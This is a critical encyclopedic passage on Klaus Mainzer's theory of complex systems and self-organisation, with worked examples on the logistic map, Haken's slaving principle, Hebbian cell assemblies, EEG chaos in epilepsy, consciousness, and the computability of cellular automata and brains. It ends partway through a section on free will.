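# Klaus Mainzer's complexity theory of brains, computers and artificial intelligence

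## Mainzer's two books and their theory of complex systems

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947) is a German philosopher of science, known mainly for a theory of how order arises. In his account, a heated liquid, a living cell, a brain and a city all have very many parts that act on one another. Under the right conditions, these parts form a large-scale pattern without a central controller, whatever they are made of. He calls such things complex systems and this process self-organisation. The mathematics comes from physics, much of it from the German physicist Hermann Haken. Mainzer applies it across the sciences and argues about what it means for minds and machines.

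Mainzer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy in Münster, where he received his doctorate in 1973 with a thesis on the foundations of mathematics. He then held chairs in Konstanz (1981–88), in Augsburg (1988–2007) and at the Technical University of Munich (TUM; 2008–16). According to TUM's profile, *Klaus Mainzer*, he turned to computer models of complex systems in the early 1990s, and his co-authors include Haken and the electrical engineer Leon Chua.

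### The books and their editions

The best-known statement of the theory is Mainzer (1994), *Thinking in Complexity: The Complex Dynamics of Matter, Mind, and Mankind*. The first edition sold out in less than a year, and a revised second edition followed (Mainzer, 1996). The second edition opens with a chapter on the move "from linear to nonlinear thinking", then covers matter, life, the mind and brain, artificial intelligence, and human society in turn, and ends with an epilogue on science and ethics.

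The fourth edition changed more than the second and third. Mainzer (2004) added a chapter on computability between the chapters on the brain and artificial intelligence, expanded the latter to include artificial life, and replaced "Complex Dynamics" in the subtitle with "Computational Dynamics". In the fifth edition, Mainzer (2007) added a chapter on economies just before the one on culture and society, bringing the book to nine chapters.

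It is unclear how much the new subtitle commits Mainzer to. In *Computational Dynamics of Complex Systems*, a review of the fourth edition, the Polish philosopher Witold Marciszewski (2007) asked whether Mainzer takes everything the mind does to be computation, or only means to write about the part that is. He found Mainzer cautious on the point. Oddly, the opening chapter had become more cautious even though the new subtitle suggests a stronger claim. In *Introduction*, Mainzer (1996) promised "a powerful mathematical strategy" for problems that cross the disciplines, provided that nonlinear dynamics governs the mind. By 2004 he had added a warning that handling a problem does not always mean computing the future, and that where chance is at work, one may understand the causes and still be unable to forecast.

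The second book, *Gehirn, Computer, Komplexität* (1997) ("Brain, Computer, Complexity"), is shorter, at 246 pages, and narrower. According to TUM's summary, Mainzer starts from the brain as a model for a new kind of computer, one that learns and organises itself instead of following a program as older machines do. He treats neural networks with learning rules as complex systems, then discusses artificial life, which uses the principles of evolution to develop hardware and software, and medical uses of neurotechnology. He also asks what we know about feeling, thinking and consciousness, and whether technical systems could develop them in an evolution that is no longer biological. He closes by considering whether the networks of human society could be "superorganisms", the next complex systems after the brain.

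### Linear and nonlinear

In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes. Mainzer's example is a weight on a spring, which swings farther the farther it is pulled. The exact test is that solutions add up, so two disturbances together produce the sum of the motions each would produce alone. In this sense, the whole is the sum of its parts. A nonlinear system fails this test. *Was sind komplexe Systeme?* ("What are complex systems?"), a German paper from Mainzer's Augsburg years, illustrates the failure with the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture in which pulsing rings spread outwards and compete instead of passing through each other and adding as light waves do.

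Most problems in the world are of the nonlinear sort, according to Mainzer (1998), in *Computer Technology and Evolution*, and only linear ones are simple to compute. The growth law he associates with the Belgian mathematician P. F. Verhulst shows what can happen. Let x(n) be the size of a population in generation n, as a share of the largest possible size, and let r be a growth factor. Then

x(n+1) = r x(n)(1 − x(n)).

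The factor 1 − x(n) stands for crowding, and it makes the law nonlinear. With r = 2.8 the population settles at about 0.643, whatever its starting size between 0 and 1. A state or pattern of motion towards which a system settles in this way is an attractor. With r = 3.2 the attractor is a pair of values, and the population alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. With r = 3.9 it never settles, and two populations that start almost equal soon have nothing to do with each other:

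| Generation | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.311 |
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.537 |
| 8 | 0.514 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.243 |
| 11 | 0.345 | 0.717 |

This is chaos in the technical sense. Mainzer stresses that the process is not random, since the law fixes every value, but long-range calculation fails in practice. He attributes this to computing time, which he says grows exponentially. That is not quite right. The accuracy needed in the starting value grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, but the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to it, so the main obstacle is usually measuring the starting value accurately enough.

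Mainzer's history also needs a correction. Verhulst worked in continuous time, where a single population can only rise or fall smoothly to its limit. The oscillation and chaos come from counting the population in separate generations. Mainzer (2009) himself notes in *Challenges of Complexity in the 21st Century* that chaos in a continuous system requires more than two dimensions.

Nonlinear systems can be predictable, although Mainzer's contrast between linear and nonlinear systems can leave the opposite impression. The law is just as nonlinear at r = 2.8 as at r = 3.9, yet at 2.8 it is easy to forecast with a calculator. Thermopedia, an online reference work on heat and fluids, makes the more general point that nonlinearity can stay "inactive" or completely change a system's behaviour, depending on the conditions. Marciszewski mistakenly counts the earth and the moon as linear systems because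 astronomers can predict eclipses. Gravity is nonlinear even between two bodies, but their orbits happen to be regular.

### The heated fluid layer

Nonlinear systems can also produce order, which matters more to Mainzer than the chaos. His standard case is the French physicist Henri Bénard's experiment, which heats a shallow layer of liquid from below. Tuckerman (2026), in *Hydrodynamic Instabilities*, explains the physics by imagining a small parcel of fluid that moves slightly but keeps its temperature, and so its density. Gravity and pressure together push the parcel back if the bottom plate is the colder one, but if it is the hotter one, a parcel that drifts upwards is lighter than the surrounding fluid and tends to keep rising.

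Friction within the liquid resists this. While the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, friction keeps the liquid at rest and heat passes through it by conduction. At a critical difference, friction is overcome and the whole layer begins to turn in regular rolls.

This case illustrates Mainzer's basic vocabulary. The temperature difference is the control parameter, a condition the experimenter sets from outside. The change from rest to rolling at the critical value is a phase transition. The strength of the rolling motion is the order parameter, one of the few large-scale quantities that describe the new pattern; its sign can indicate which way a given roll turns. Both directions are equally possible, and Mainzer points out that tiny initial fluctuations determine which one occurs, so nobody can predict the outcome. With more heat, the rolls begin to oscillate, and eventually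 the flow becomes chaotic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz used equations from this experiment to model the weather.

Mainzer distinguishes the rolls from a second kind of order, which he calls conservative self-organisation. For example, a piece of iron becomes magnetic as it cools, when the small magnets inside it line up, and it stays magnetic without a continuing supply of energy. The rolls are dissipative, meaning that they last only as long as energy flows through the liquid. He adds that living cells must have something of both kinds, since they need a constant supply of energy and material but do not fall apart the moment it stops.

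### Haken's slaving principle

Mainzer adopts Haken's explanation of how one or two quantities can describe a liquid made of countless molecules. Close to a transition, nearly all the variables of a system die down quickly after a disturbance, while a few change slowly and can grow. The fast variables adjust so quickly that the slow ones, called order parameters, determine their values. Mainzer sums this up in the slogan "long-living systems dominate short-living systems," and Haken called it *Versklavung*, or slaving.

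Mainzer explains the principle in words, but two equations are enough to show it at work. Let u be a slow variable and s a fast one:

du/dt = λu − us

ds/dt = −γs + u²

Here λ is the control parameter, and γ is a large positive number that sets how quickly s dies down. Because s reacts so fast, it is always close to the value at which its own rate of change is zero. Setting −γs + u² = 0 gives s ≈ u²/γ. The fast variable now has no independent life, and one can put its value into the first equation:

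du/dt = λu − u³/γ.

This step reduces the system from two variables to one, and in the liquid it eliminates an enormous number of variables. The states in which u no longer changes are the solutions of u(λ − u²/γ) = 0. If λ is negative, the only solution is u = 0, and every disturbance fades. If λ is positive, u = 0 is still a solution but is unstable, so small disturbances grow, and two new states appear at u = ±√(λγ).

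If λ = 0.1 and γ = 10, then λγ = 1 and the two ordered states are u = 1 and u = −1, with s = 0.1 in both. The variable s adjusts in about 0.1 units of time, whereas u needs about 10 units, a hundred times as long, to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). A system that starts at u = 0.01 has come most of the way to 1 by time 60, and one that starts at −0.01 goes to −1. The reduced equation loses little accuracy. After a small push away from u = 1, it gives a return rate of 0.2, and the full pair of equations gives 0.204.

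The word "slaving" describes only half of the relationship between the two variables. The fast variable s follows the slow variable u, but it also limits u's growth and so fixes the size of the ordered state. Without s, the first equation would be du/dt = λu, and u would grow forever. Mainzer's term "circular causality" is better, since the parts produce the pattern and the pattern acts back on the parts. The derivation also depends on the gap between the two time scales. Far above the threshold, where λ is no longer small compared with γ, the approximation fails, and Mainzer accordingly limits the principle to the neighbourhood of instability points.

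### Emergence, and the charge of physicalism

Philosophers have long used the word emergence for the appearance of something new that the parts alone do not seem to explain. For Mainzer, the emergence of order is "nichts Mystisches" (nothing mystical). Mathematically, it is the appearance of new solutions of nonlinear equations when a control parameter reaches a critical value. The small example above fits this definition, since it has states at ±1 when λ = 0.1 but not when λ = −0.1. The new state can also be harmful. Mainzer counts ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic and often fatal quivering of the heart, as a case of emergence.

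Mainzer applies the idea to evolution, markets and thought using equations from physics, which invites the objection that he is reducing everything to physics. He denies this, calling the approach "keineswegs ein Physikalismus" (by no means a physicalism), and gives two reasons. First, the mathematics is not tied to one application, so the same equation can describe molecules or animals. Second, the new state cannot be explained from the single elements, only from the dynamics of their interaction.

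The second reason seems to us a weak case against physicalism. Reductionists claim that the molecules and their interactions together explain a convection roll, and in the heated layer they do. Hardly any physicist believes that a single molecule explains it. Emergence in Mainzer's sense is compatible with physicalism. He has a better argument elsewhere in the same paper, where he says that the laws of thermodynamics are not enough to explain life, because a cell builds itself from instructions coded in its DNA, and that the genes in turn do not determine what a brain learns. Each level needs a mechanism that the level below does not already provide. This is a reason for biology to have its own concepts and methods, but it does not show that anything non-physical is involved.

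The first reason is sound but limited. Mainzer mentions that the three equations Lorenz used for the weather can also model two species living in symbiosis on one source of food, and nobody would conclude that the animals are a kind of weather. But an equation that fits animals and air equally well cannot by itself explain either. Somebody has to say what the letters stand for, measure those quantities, and show that the parts interact as the equation requires.

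The common mathematics does explain why very different systems behave alike near a transition. In the example, u = √(λγ), so four times the distance from the threshold gives twice the order. Any system that reduces to the same equation must follow this square-root rule, whatever it consists of. The rule is testable, and it sometimes fails. In real magnets close to the critical temperature, the magnetisation grows more nearly as a cube root, because of fluctuations that the simple equation leaves out. Mainzer concedes that the scheme of phase transitions he takes from the physicist Lev Landau does not hold everywhere, mainly because it treats fluctuations inadequately, and he keeps it as a heuristic.

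Similar patterns can also mislead researchers about causes. For decades physicists thought rising warm fluid produced the hexagonal cells in Bénard's original experiments. In the 1950s they found that surface tension had driven them. The two mechanisms produce similar cells and similar equations near the threshold, so physicists could tell them apart only by studying the forces involved.

How much the theory explains depends on the field. For the heated liquid, physicists can calculate the critical temperature difference in advance from the properties of the fluid and the depth of the layer. Road traffic is an intermediate case. The density of cars is a control parameter that researchers can measure, and jams do form as it rises, but nobody has an equation for the individual driver. The theory explains much less about public opinion. Mainzer describes majorities as order parameters that form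 in a more or less "heated" situation, but he gives no way to measure how heated a debate is. Without such a measure, the language of phase transitions redescribes what a historian already knew. He acknowledges some of these limits. In *Was sind komplexe Systeme?* he says that equations of motion for individual human behaviour are generally lacking, and that researchers studying the brain had so far worked out only cases with few dimensions, such as epilepsy. In 2009 he writes that the question is how to "select, interpret and quantify" the right variables, but he doesn't pursue it, although the theory's claim to explain depends on the answer.

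Reviewers have mostly praised the book's range and clarity and said little about this problem. The extracts on the publisher's page for Mainzer's *Thinking in Complexity* are favourable, but the publisher chose them. Anutosh Moitra, in *The Industrial Physicist*, found it "outstandingly readable", and Yuri Rogovchenko recommended the fifth edition as both a gentle introduction and an encyclopedia. Albert Mullin came closest to raising the problem when he highly recommended the fourth edition as a source of "intuitive basic ideas in the need of rigorous formulation". Marciszewski complained that the term "complex system" is used too broadly, since any system with several parts is complex in some sense, and proposed reserving it for nonlinear systems that change in time. He also said that he lacked the expertise to check whether the book's statements are correct. A reviewer of another book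 in the field, writing in Slate (2016), judged complexity theory in general more harshly and described its analogies between slime moulds, cellular automata and free markets as "sometimes very inexact".

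## The brain as a self-organising system

Mainzer follows Haken in treating the brain, like the heated liquid, as a self-organising system. Haken (2016), in *The Brain as a Synergetic and Physical System*, dates his proposal to 1982 and contrasts it with the neurophysiologist John Eccles's view that the brain was a computer and the mind its programmer. Mainzer combines the proposal with an older theory of learning. He also extends it to consciousness, which Haken declines to do.

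### From neurons to cell assemblies

Mainzer (2005), in *The Embodied Mind*, puts the number of neurons in the human brain at about 10^11 and the number of connections between them, the synapses, at about 10^14. A neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires, sending a brief pulse to other neurons, if the total passes a threshold. Learning changes the strength of the synapses. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that if one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form, Hebb's rule is

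change in w = η × x × y,

where w is the strength of the connection, x and y are 1 if the two neurons fire and 0 if they do not, and η is a small learning step.

An example shows how this rule produces a group. Suppose that five neurons are all connected to one another with strength 0.1, and that each fires when its input reaches 1. Each time an object makes all five fire together, every connection grows by 0.05. After four occasions the strength is 0.30. If only three of the neurons then fire, the other two each receive 0.90 and stay silent. After the fifth occasion the strength is 0.35, so the same three neurons give the other two 1.05 each, and they fire as well. From then on, a part of the object that makes three of the neurons fire is enough to activate the whole group.

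Such a group is called a cell assembly. Mainzer treats assemblies as the brain's counterpart to the rolls in the liquid and describes their activity with order parameters. No single neuron contains the pattern, and no "mother neuron" thinks or feels for the others.

Mainzer writes that Hebb "discovered" the rule, but Hebb proposed it as a hypothesis, and experimental support came decades later. The rule is also incomplete. On its own it only strengthens connections, so the assemblies would eventually merge, whereas real synapses also weaken. In *Was sind komplexe Systeme?* Mainzer says that PET scans show the brain's switching patterns in real time, but PET mostly tracks blood flow or metabolism over a minute or so, which is far too slow to show neurons joining and leaving an assembly.

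### The binding problem

When someone sees a red ball roll past a blue box, partly different groups of neurons respond to the colours, the shapes and the movement. Yet the person doesn't mix up the colours and see a blue ball and a red box. The binding problem is the question of how the brain keeps each object's features together.

Mainzer presents two answers. In the first, which he attributes to the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow, specialised neurons respond to single features, others to combinations of features, and so on up to a "grandmother cell" that would fire only for one's grandmother. Mainzer objects that the number of neurons required grows too quickly. The arithmetic supports his objection, since eleven features with ten possible values each allow 10^11 combinations, one for every neuron in the brain.

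He goes too far, however, when he says observation has refuted the theory. Barlow expected a number of specialised neurons to represent a scene together, not a single one. In 2005, the year of Mainzer's paper, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to very different pictures of one famous person and to few other pictures. Many such neurons probably respond to each pictured person, but highly specialised cells do exist.

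Mainzer prefers the answer of the German neurophysiologist Wolf Singer, that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony. Neurons responding to another object fire together at other moments, so timing shows which features belong together. A neuron can join different assemblies at different times, so the brain does not need a separate cell for every combination of features. In 1989 Singer's group found that neurons responding to different parts of a cat's field of view fired in synchrony when one long bar moved across both parts, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions.

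The main difficulty is that synchrony can label the features that belong together, but another process has to determine which features those are. It is also unclear how common synchrony is in an alert brain. El Boustani and Destexhe (2009), in *Does brain activity stem from high-dimensional chaotic dynamics?*, describe recordings from eight electrodes in the cortex of awake cats. The neurons fired so irregularly that their statistics matched those of cells firing at random and independently. The recordings did not test binding and could have missed brief synchrony among a few cells.

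Singer's answer is still one hypothesis among several, though Mainzer presents it as settled. The Dutch neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema argued in 2023 that neurons bind features by firing faster and need not synchronise. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which tests rival theories of consciousness against each other, published recordings from 256 people looking at pictures. One of the theories predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture, but the researchers did not find this. They did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what the person saw. The result counts against the idea that synchrony holds a percept together for as long as it lasts, but not against synchrony playing a briefer role.

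### Recognition as competition

Mainzer takes his account of pattern recognition from Haken. Haken's program stores a set of pictures, for example faces, each as a list of grey values. A new picture, perhaps showing only part of a face, overlaps with each stored pattern to some degree. Let d(k) be the strength of stored pattern k. These strengths are the order parameters, and they compete:

rate of change of d(k) = d(k) [λ(k) − B × (sum of the other d²) − C × (sum of all d²)].

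Here λ(k) stands for the attention that pattern k receives, B for how strongly the patterns suppress one another, and C for a general limit on growth. With two patterns and B = C = 1, the equations are

rate of change of d(1) = d(1) [λ(1) − d(1)² − 2d(2)²]

rate of change of d(2) = d(2) [λ(2) − d(2)² − 2d(1)²].

Suppose that both patterns receive the same attention, λ = 1, and that the new picture overlaps with the first by 0.6 and with the second by 0.4:

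| Time | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The first pattern wins, and when the attention parameters λ(1) and λ(2) are equal, the pattern that is ahead always wins. The equations imply that the ratio of the order parameters, d(1)/d(2), grows at the relative rate λ(1) − λ(2) + B[d(1)² − d(2)²]. With equal λs, this rate is positive whenever the first pattern is ahead, so its lead can only increase. By the slaving principle, the grey values follow the order parameters, and the picture turns into the first stored face. The program can therefore restore a whole face from a part of it, such as the nose. Haken compares this to a liquid layer in which the experimenter sets up a single roll and the rest of the layer then aligns with it.

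Mainzer interprets recognition as "a kind of phase transition". The words "a kind of" are necessary because no control parameter passes a critical value in this example. Attention stays at 1 throughout, and the system settles into one of two attractors that were there from the start. The comparison with the liquid is also imperfect because the rolls form without anyone storing them, whereas Haken designed his equations to have one attractor for each stored pattern. He either enters the necessary values by hand or has the program learn them from examples.

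### Reversible figures

The term phase transition fits reversible figures better, such as the drawing that can be seen as either two faces in profile or a vase. Haken assumes that attention to a percept fades once the viewer has recognised it. Suppose the viewer sees the faces (pattern 1), so that d(1)² = λ(1), and only a trace of the vase is present. In the example above, this trace grows at the relative rate λ(2) − 2λ(1). With both λs at 1, the rate is −1 and the trace dies out. If attention to the faces, λ(1), falls to 0.6, the rate is −0.2 and the viewer still sees faces. At 0.4 the rate is +0.2, so the trace grows and the viewer comes to see the vase.

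The critical value is 0.5, half the attention available for the vase. After the switch, attention to the faces, λ(1), recovers while attention to the vase, λ(2), fades, and the faces return when λ(2) has fallen below half of λ(1). Between these two points either image is stable, so what a person sees depends on what they saw before. Haken illustrates this with a series of drawings that change gradually from a man's face into a kneeling woman. Viewers switch at different places depending on which direction they go through the series.

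Ditzinger and Haken (1990), in *The impact of fluctuations on the recognition of ambiguous patterns*, added random fluctuations to the attention parameters. They reported excellent agreement with the switching times that psychologists had measured, including how the distribution of those times depends on the size of the visual field. This is a success for the model, but it does not show that λ corresponds to anything in particular in the brain, and a different mechanism of fatigue plus noise might match the times too.

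Mainzer uses reversible figures, such as the drawing that can be seen as a vase or two faces, to argue against the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive wholes. He says they held that no mechanical procedure could produce the sudden switch from one image to the other. He answers them with a chip that settles on the faces or the vase depending on a few pixels. That explains which image comes first, but not why it later gives way to the other. His account of the school is also too sweeping. Haken notes that Wolfgang Köhler, a leading Gestalt psychologist, had already proposed in 1920 that fading attention causes the switch, although without equations.

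The equations and the analogy between percepts and order parameters are therefore Haken's, and the idea of fading attention is older. Mainzer's contribution is to combine them with Hebb's assemblies and Singer's synchrony into a single account of the mind. These ideas are less closely connected than he suggests. Haken derived both the recognition equations and synchronous firing from his model of single neurons, but under different conditions, so a brain could recognise patterns by competition without its neurons firing synchronously.

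The best experimental support for Haken's approach comes from movement. In 1981 the neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to move their index fingers in parallel, faster and faster. At a critical speed, the fingers switched involuntarily to a mirror-image movement. Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with one order parameter, the difference in phase between the fingers, and with speed as the control parameter. Their model predicted that the fingers would not switch back when the speed fell again, and that just before the switch the movement would become more variable and recover more slowly from disturbances. Kelso's group confirmed these predictions, even quantitatively. The experimenters could measure both parameters, which is rarely possible in studies of thought.

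### Chaos in epilepsy

Mainzer gives epilepsy as an example of a brain state that researchers have studied mathematically, and says they have demonstrated a chaotic attractor in it. The claim goes back to Babloyantz and Destexhe (1986), in *Low-dimensional chaos in an instance of epilepsy*. They analysed a recording of the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) from an absence seizure, in which a person briefly loses awareness.

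An EEG channel gives only one number at a time, but one can reconstruct an attractor from it by plotting each value against slightly earlier ones. One then counts how many pairs of points lie closer together than a distance r. If the points form a line, doubling r doubles the count, and if they fill a surface, doubling r quadruples the count. In general the count grows as r^D, where D is the correlation dimension, a rough measure of how many variables are involved. As one adds more earlier values to the plot, D levels off for an attractor with few dimensions but keeps rising for random noise.

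Babloyantz and Destexhe found a dimension of 2.05 during the seizure, compared with 4.05 in deep sleep. They also found a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that nearby states move apart exponentially, as they do in chaotic systems. They concluded that the seizure had a chaotic attractor and that brain activity was deterministic.

The physicist James Theiler tested the evidence for chaos in another seizure recording. This kind of seizure produces a nearly regular series of spikes and waves. In *On the Evidence for Low-Dimensional Chaos in an Epileptic Electroencephalogram* (1994; journal publication 1995), Theiler cut the recording into single cycles and shuffled them. If chaos governs the small differences between cycles, each cycle helps determine the next, and shuffling destroys that connection. He compared the original with the shuffled versions on three measures, including dimension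 and Lyapunov exponent. According to *Nonlinear dynamics of epileptic seizures on basis of intracranial EEG recordings* (Pijn, Velis and colleagues, 1997), Theiler found no clear low dimension, and the original's results hardly differed from those of the randomised signals.

Theiler did not use the 1986 recording, so he did not directly refute that result. His test also has a practical weakness. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* explains that shuffled cycles often do not join up, and shifting them until they do can create false long-term correlations. Still, the test shows that a low dimension and a positive exponent are not enough to establish chaos. In *EEG spike and wave modeled by a stochastic limit-cycle*, Hernandez and colleagues (1996) proposed a simpler explanation, a regular cycle disturbed by noise.

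Mainzer's general picture of seizures is compatible with this alternative, because a self-sustaining cycle is itself an attractor of a nonlinear system, even if it is not chaotic. Later evidence mostly supports that picture. Pijn and colleagues recorded from inside the skull of a patient with temporal lobe epilepsy and found that seizures often, though not always, began as an oscillation with few dimensions, mainly near their source. In *Comparative analysis of time irreversibility and amplitude irreversibility based on joint permutation* (2022), seizure recordings differed clearly from randomised linear versions of themselves, but some recordings from healthy people did not.

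The healthy waking brain is the harder case for Mainzer. Theiler and Rapp, in *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, traced an earlier finding of few dimensions in normal EEGs to an artefact. The original analysis had sampled the signal so densely that neighbouring values were alike only because they were close in time. Destexhe, who had co-written the 1986 paper, and El Boustani report low dimensions in deep sleep and seizures but not in waking, when the EEG looks more like a random process. They suggest that the waking EEG may be chaos with very many dimensions.

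A description by a few order parameters therefore works best for the whole brain when the person is not thinking at all. Kelso's fingers show that it can also work for a particular task in a waking person. But the step from there to thought in general remains a research programme, which is what Mainzer himself calls it in *Was sind komplexe Systeme?*

### Consciousness and the unconscious

Mainzer's account of consciousness adds another level of assemblies. One assembly might represent a cat that a person sees, and a second might respond to the first and so represent the seeing of the cat. In *Complex Systems and the Evolution of Mind-Brain*, Mainzer (1996) calls these second-level assemblies "meta-cell-assemblies" and reports the idea that consciousness and self-consciousness depend on how fast the brain produces them. He attributes the idea to other scientists, who he says "even speculate"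 about it. The likely source is the German neurobiologist Hans Flohr, who in 1991 linked consciousness to the rate at which the brain forms assemblies. The idea is testable, since drugs that slow the formation of assemblies should also reduce consciousness.

Mainzer interprets the Freudian unconscious as a partial switching off of order parameters that belong to certain states of attention. In Haken's equation, a pattern with λ below zero remains stored but cannot grow. This gives a clear meaning to the idea of a memory that is present but inaccessible. It omits Freud's distinctive claim that people keep certain thoughts out of consciousness because those thoughts are unwelcome. Mainzer says only that dreams and emotions also "seem to be governed by nonlinear dynamics".

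Mainzer's later claims are bolder. In 2009, he describes the brain as monitoring and mapping its own bodily, cognitive and emotional states, and interprets self-consciousness as the dominating order parameters of this process. He concludes that nonlinear dynamics can explain even "qualia", philosophers' word for what an experience is like, such as the painfulness of pain. The intervening evidence does not justify this change from speculation to explanation. A few lines earlier, he says only that attractors are "correlated with" perceptions, thoughts and perhaps consciousness, and the theory should explain that correlation.

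The objection is old. Stadler (2008), in *Die funktionale Rolle des Bewusstseins* ("The functional role of consciousness"), begins with the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond, who argued in 1872 that science would never explain how matter and consciousness are related. Applied to Mainzer, the objection is that order parameters describe what the brain does, and may explain how it recognises a face, switches between two figures or reports its own state, but leave open why experience accompanies any of this. Haken saw the problem but said he would not discuss the "ontological questions" his theory raises.

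Mainzer's texts suggest a reply based on the history of biology. He argues that people once thought life required a special kind of cause only because they thought of causes as linear. Once scientists understood how cells maintain and copy themselves, they no longer needed a life force to explain life. Perhaps researchers will also be able to explain experience without a special cause once they understand how a brain represents its own states and those of its body. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because self-representation could explain why experiences belong to someone and why people believe experiences are hard to explain.

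But it is not sufficient. To explain life, biologists had to explain activities such as growth and reproduction, and a mechanism can explain an activity completely. Experience does not seem to be only an activity. Mainzer comes close to admitting this in *The Embodied Mind*, where he says that network models of emotion are "only behavioral" and that producing feelings would require embodying them in neurochemical brains and bodies. If so, feeling depends on the material as well as the dynamics. This position is defensible but hard to reconcile with his 2009 claim, and he does not say what the neurochemistry would add.

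## Cellular automata and the limits of prediction

Quantities change smoothly in Haken's equations, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps. Mainzer connects the two through cellular automata, which he treats both as computers and as complex systems. He uses them to argue that there are limits to how far anyone can predict nature, including what a person will do next.

### Turing machines and cellular automata

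A Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a finite program and an endless tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time and, as the program directs, writes a symbol, moves along the tape or stops. Logicians generally accept Church's thesis, that such a machine can carry out every procedure with fixed rules, so "computable" normally means "computable by a Turing machine".

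A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same simple rule from the states of their neighbours. The simplest interesting kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's new state depends on itself and the cells to its left and right. Three cells have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. Rule 110 is 01101110:

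| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 110, the row 0001000 becomes 0011000. The third cell and its neighbours form the pattern 001, so that cell becomes 1. The fourth cell's pattern is 010, so it stays 1, and the fifth's is 100, so it stays 0. All the others have the pattern 000 and stay 0. In the next step, the patterns for the second, third and fourth cells are 001, 011 and 110, which all produce 1, so the row becomes 0111000. In the step after that, the middle cell of the block has the pattern 111 and becomes 0, and the new row is 1101000. Gaps like this one develop into an irregular pattern in which moving structures collide. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook used these structures as signals to show that rule 110 can carry out any computation that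 a Turing machine can.

Mainzer compares the eight results to the DNA of an artificial organism. He also holds that every natural system has a corresponding computational system, an idea he traces to the philosopher Leibniz, who called living bodies natural automata. But Leibniz added that they infinitely surpass all artificial automata, so his view gives little support to an equivalence between natural and computational systems.

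### Processes without a shortcut

Some automata are easy to predict. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the row starts with a single 1, then after 1,024 steps the only cells that are 1 are the two that lie 1,024 places to the left and right of the start. We can work this out without running the automaton because rule 90 is a form of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the patterns that grow from separate cells add up, as motions do in a linear system.

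Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut and one must run it to learn the result. He believes that rule 110 and many natural processes are irreducible. The strongest evidence for rule 110 is a proof by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods (2006) that predicting it is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. If a widely held conjecture is true, even a vast number of processors working in parallel could not drastically shorten the work.

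However, an automaton that is irreducible in its exact details can still be predictable at a coarser scale. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found this in 2004 by grouping cells into blocks and keeping only part of the information about each block. This matters for Mainzer because order parameters are also coarse descriptions, and his theory of the brain depends on their being simpler than a description of the individual neurons.

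### "Computational" but not "computable"

In *The Embodied Mind*, Mainzer uses automata to argue that even if we knew all the rules by which atoms, molecules, cells and neurons interact, we might still be unable to compute the behaviour of the whole. He concludes that natural systems are computational but not necessarily computable. He adds that in many cases "there is no finite program" for forecasting an automaton's random patterns, and that their development is incompressible.

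Taken literally, this is wrong. The table for rule 110 is a finite program. Finding the row a million steps after a single 1 takes about half a trillion cell updates, which a laptop can do in minutes. The pattern is also compressible, since the rule, the starting row and the number of steps describe it completely. Only the running time is hard to shorten. Mainzer himself says that a computer can simulate every cellular automaton, which makes them all computable in the usual sense.

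His wording conflates three different claims. The strongest is that no algorithm for making the prediction exists. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rule 110 can imitate any program, so there are also questions about its unlimited future that no algorithm can answer for every starting row. But this requires an endless row. A ring of 149 cells has only 2¹⁴⁹ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and running it for long enough would answer any question about its future. The same is true of a brain if it has a finite number of distinguishable states and a fixed environment, though the run would be impractically long.

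Irreducibility is the weaker claim that no shortcut exists. Mainzer concludes from it that to know the future "we must wait and observe the actual development". That doesn't follow, because a forecaster who has to go through every step can still go through them faster than nature does. Weather services do roughly this when they simulate a simplified atmosphere step by step and produce tomorrow's forecast by this evening.

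For the brain, Mainzer can defend only the remaining claim, that no forecast is practical. He compares the brain, with its 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, to a system of many planets, whose mutual attraction can make their long-term motion chaotic even though the law of gravity is well known. At best, he says, one can detect some patterns in the brain and compute short-term trends, as with clouds.

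A model that updated each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses once a millisecond would make 10¹⁷ updates a second, and the largest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Such a model would leave out most of the chemistry, but it would not be impossibly large. Measuring all those connections in a living person, along with everything that person is about to see and hear, would be harder. If small errors grow in the brain as they do in the weather, predictions based on even very good measurements would soon become unreliable. Prediction can fail in this way without irreducibility. The discrete form of Verhulst's population law, which has a single variable, is just as hard to forecast in its chaotic range.

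### Free will

Mainzer argues against the world depicted in Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report*, in which the police forecast crimes and act before anyone commits them. If thoughts were determined and computable, he writes, people could not be responsible for what they do, and physicians and neural engineers should replace lawyers and teachers. He answers that interacting neurons produce random noise with "islands of structured patterns". He concludes that the brain's dynamics are stochastic, or partly random, and that this makes free will "at least possible".

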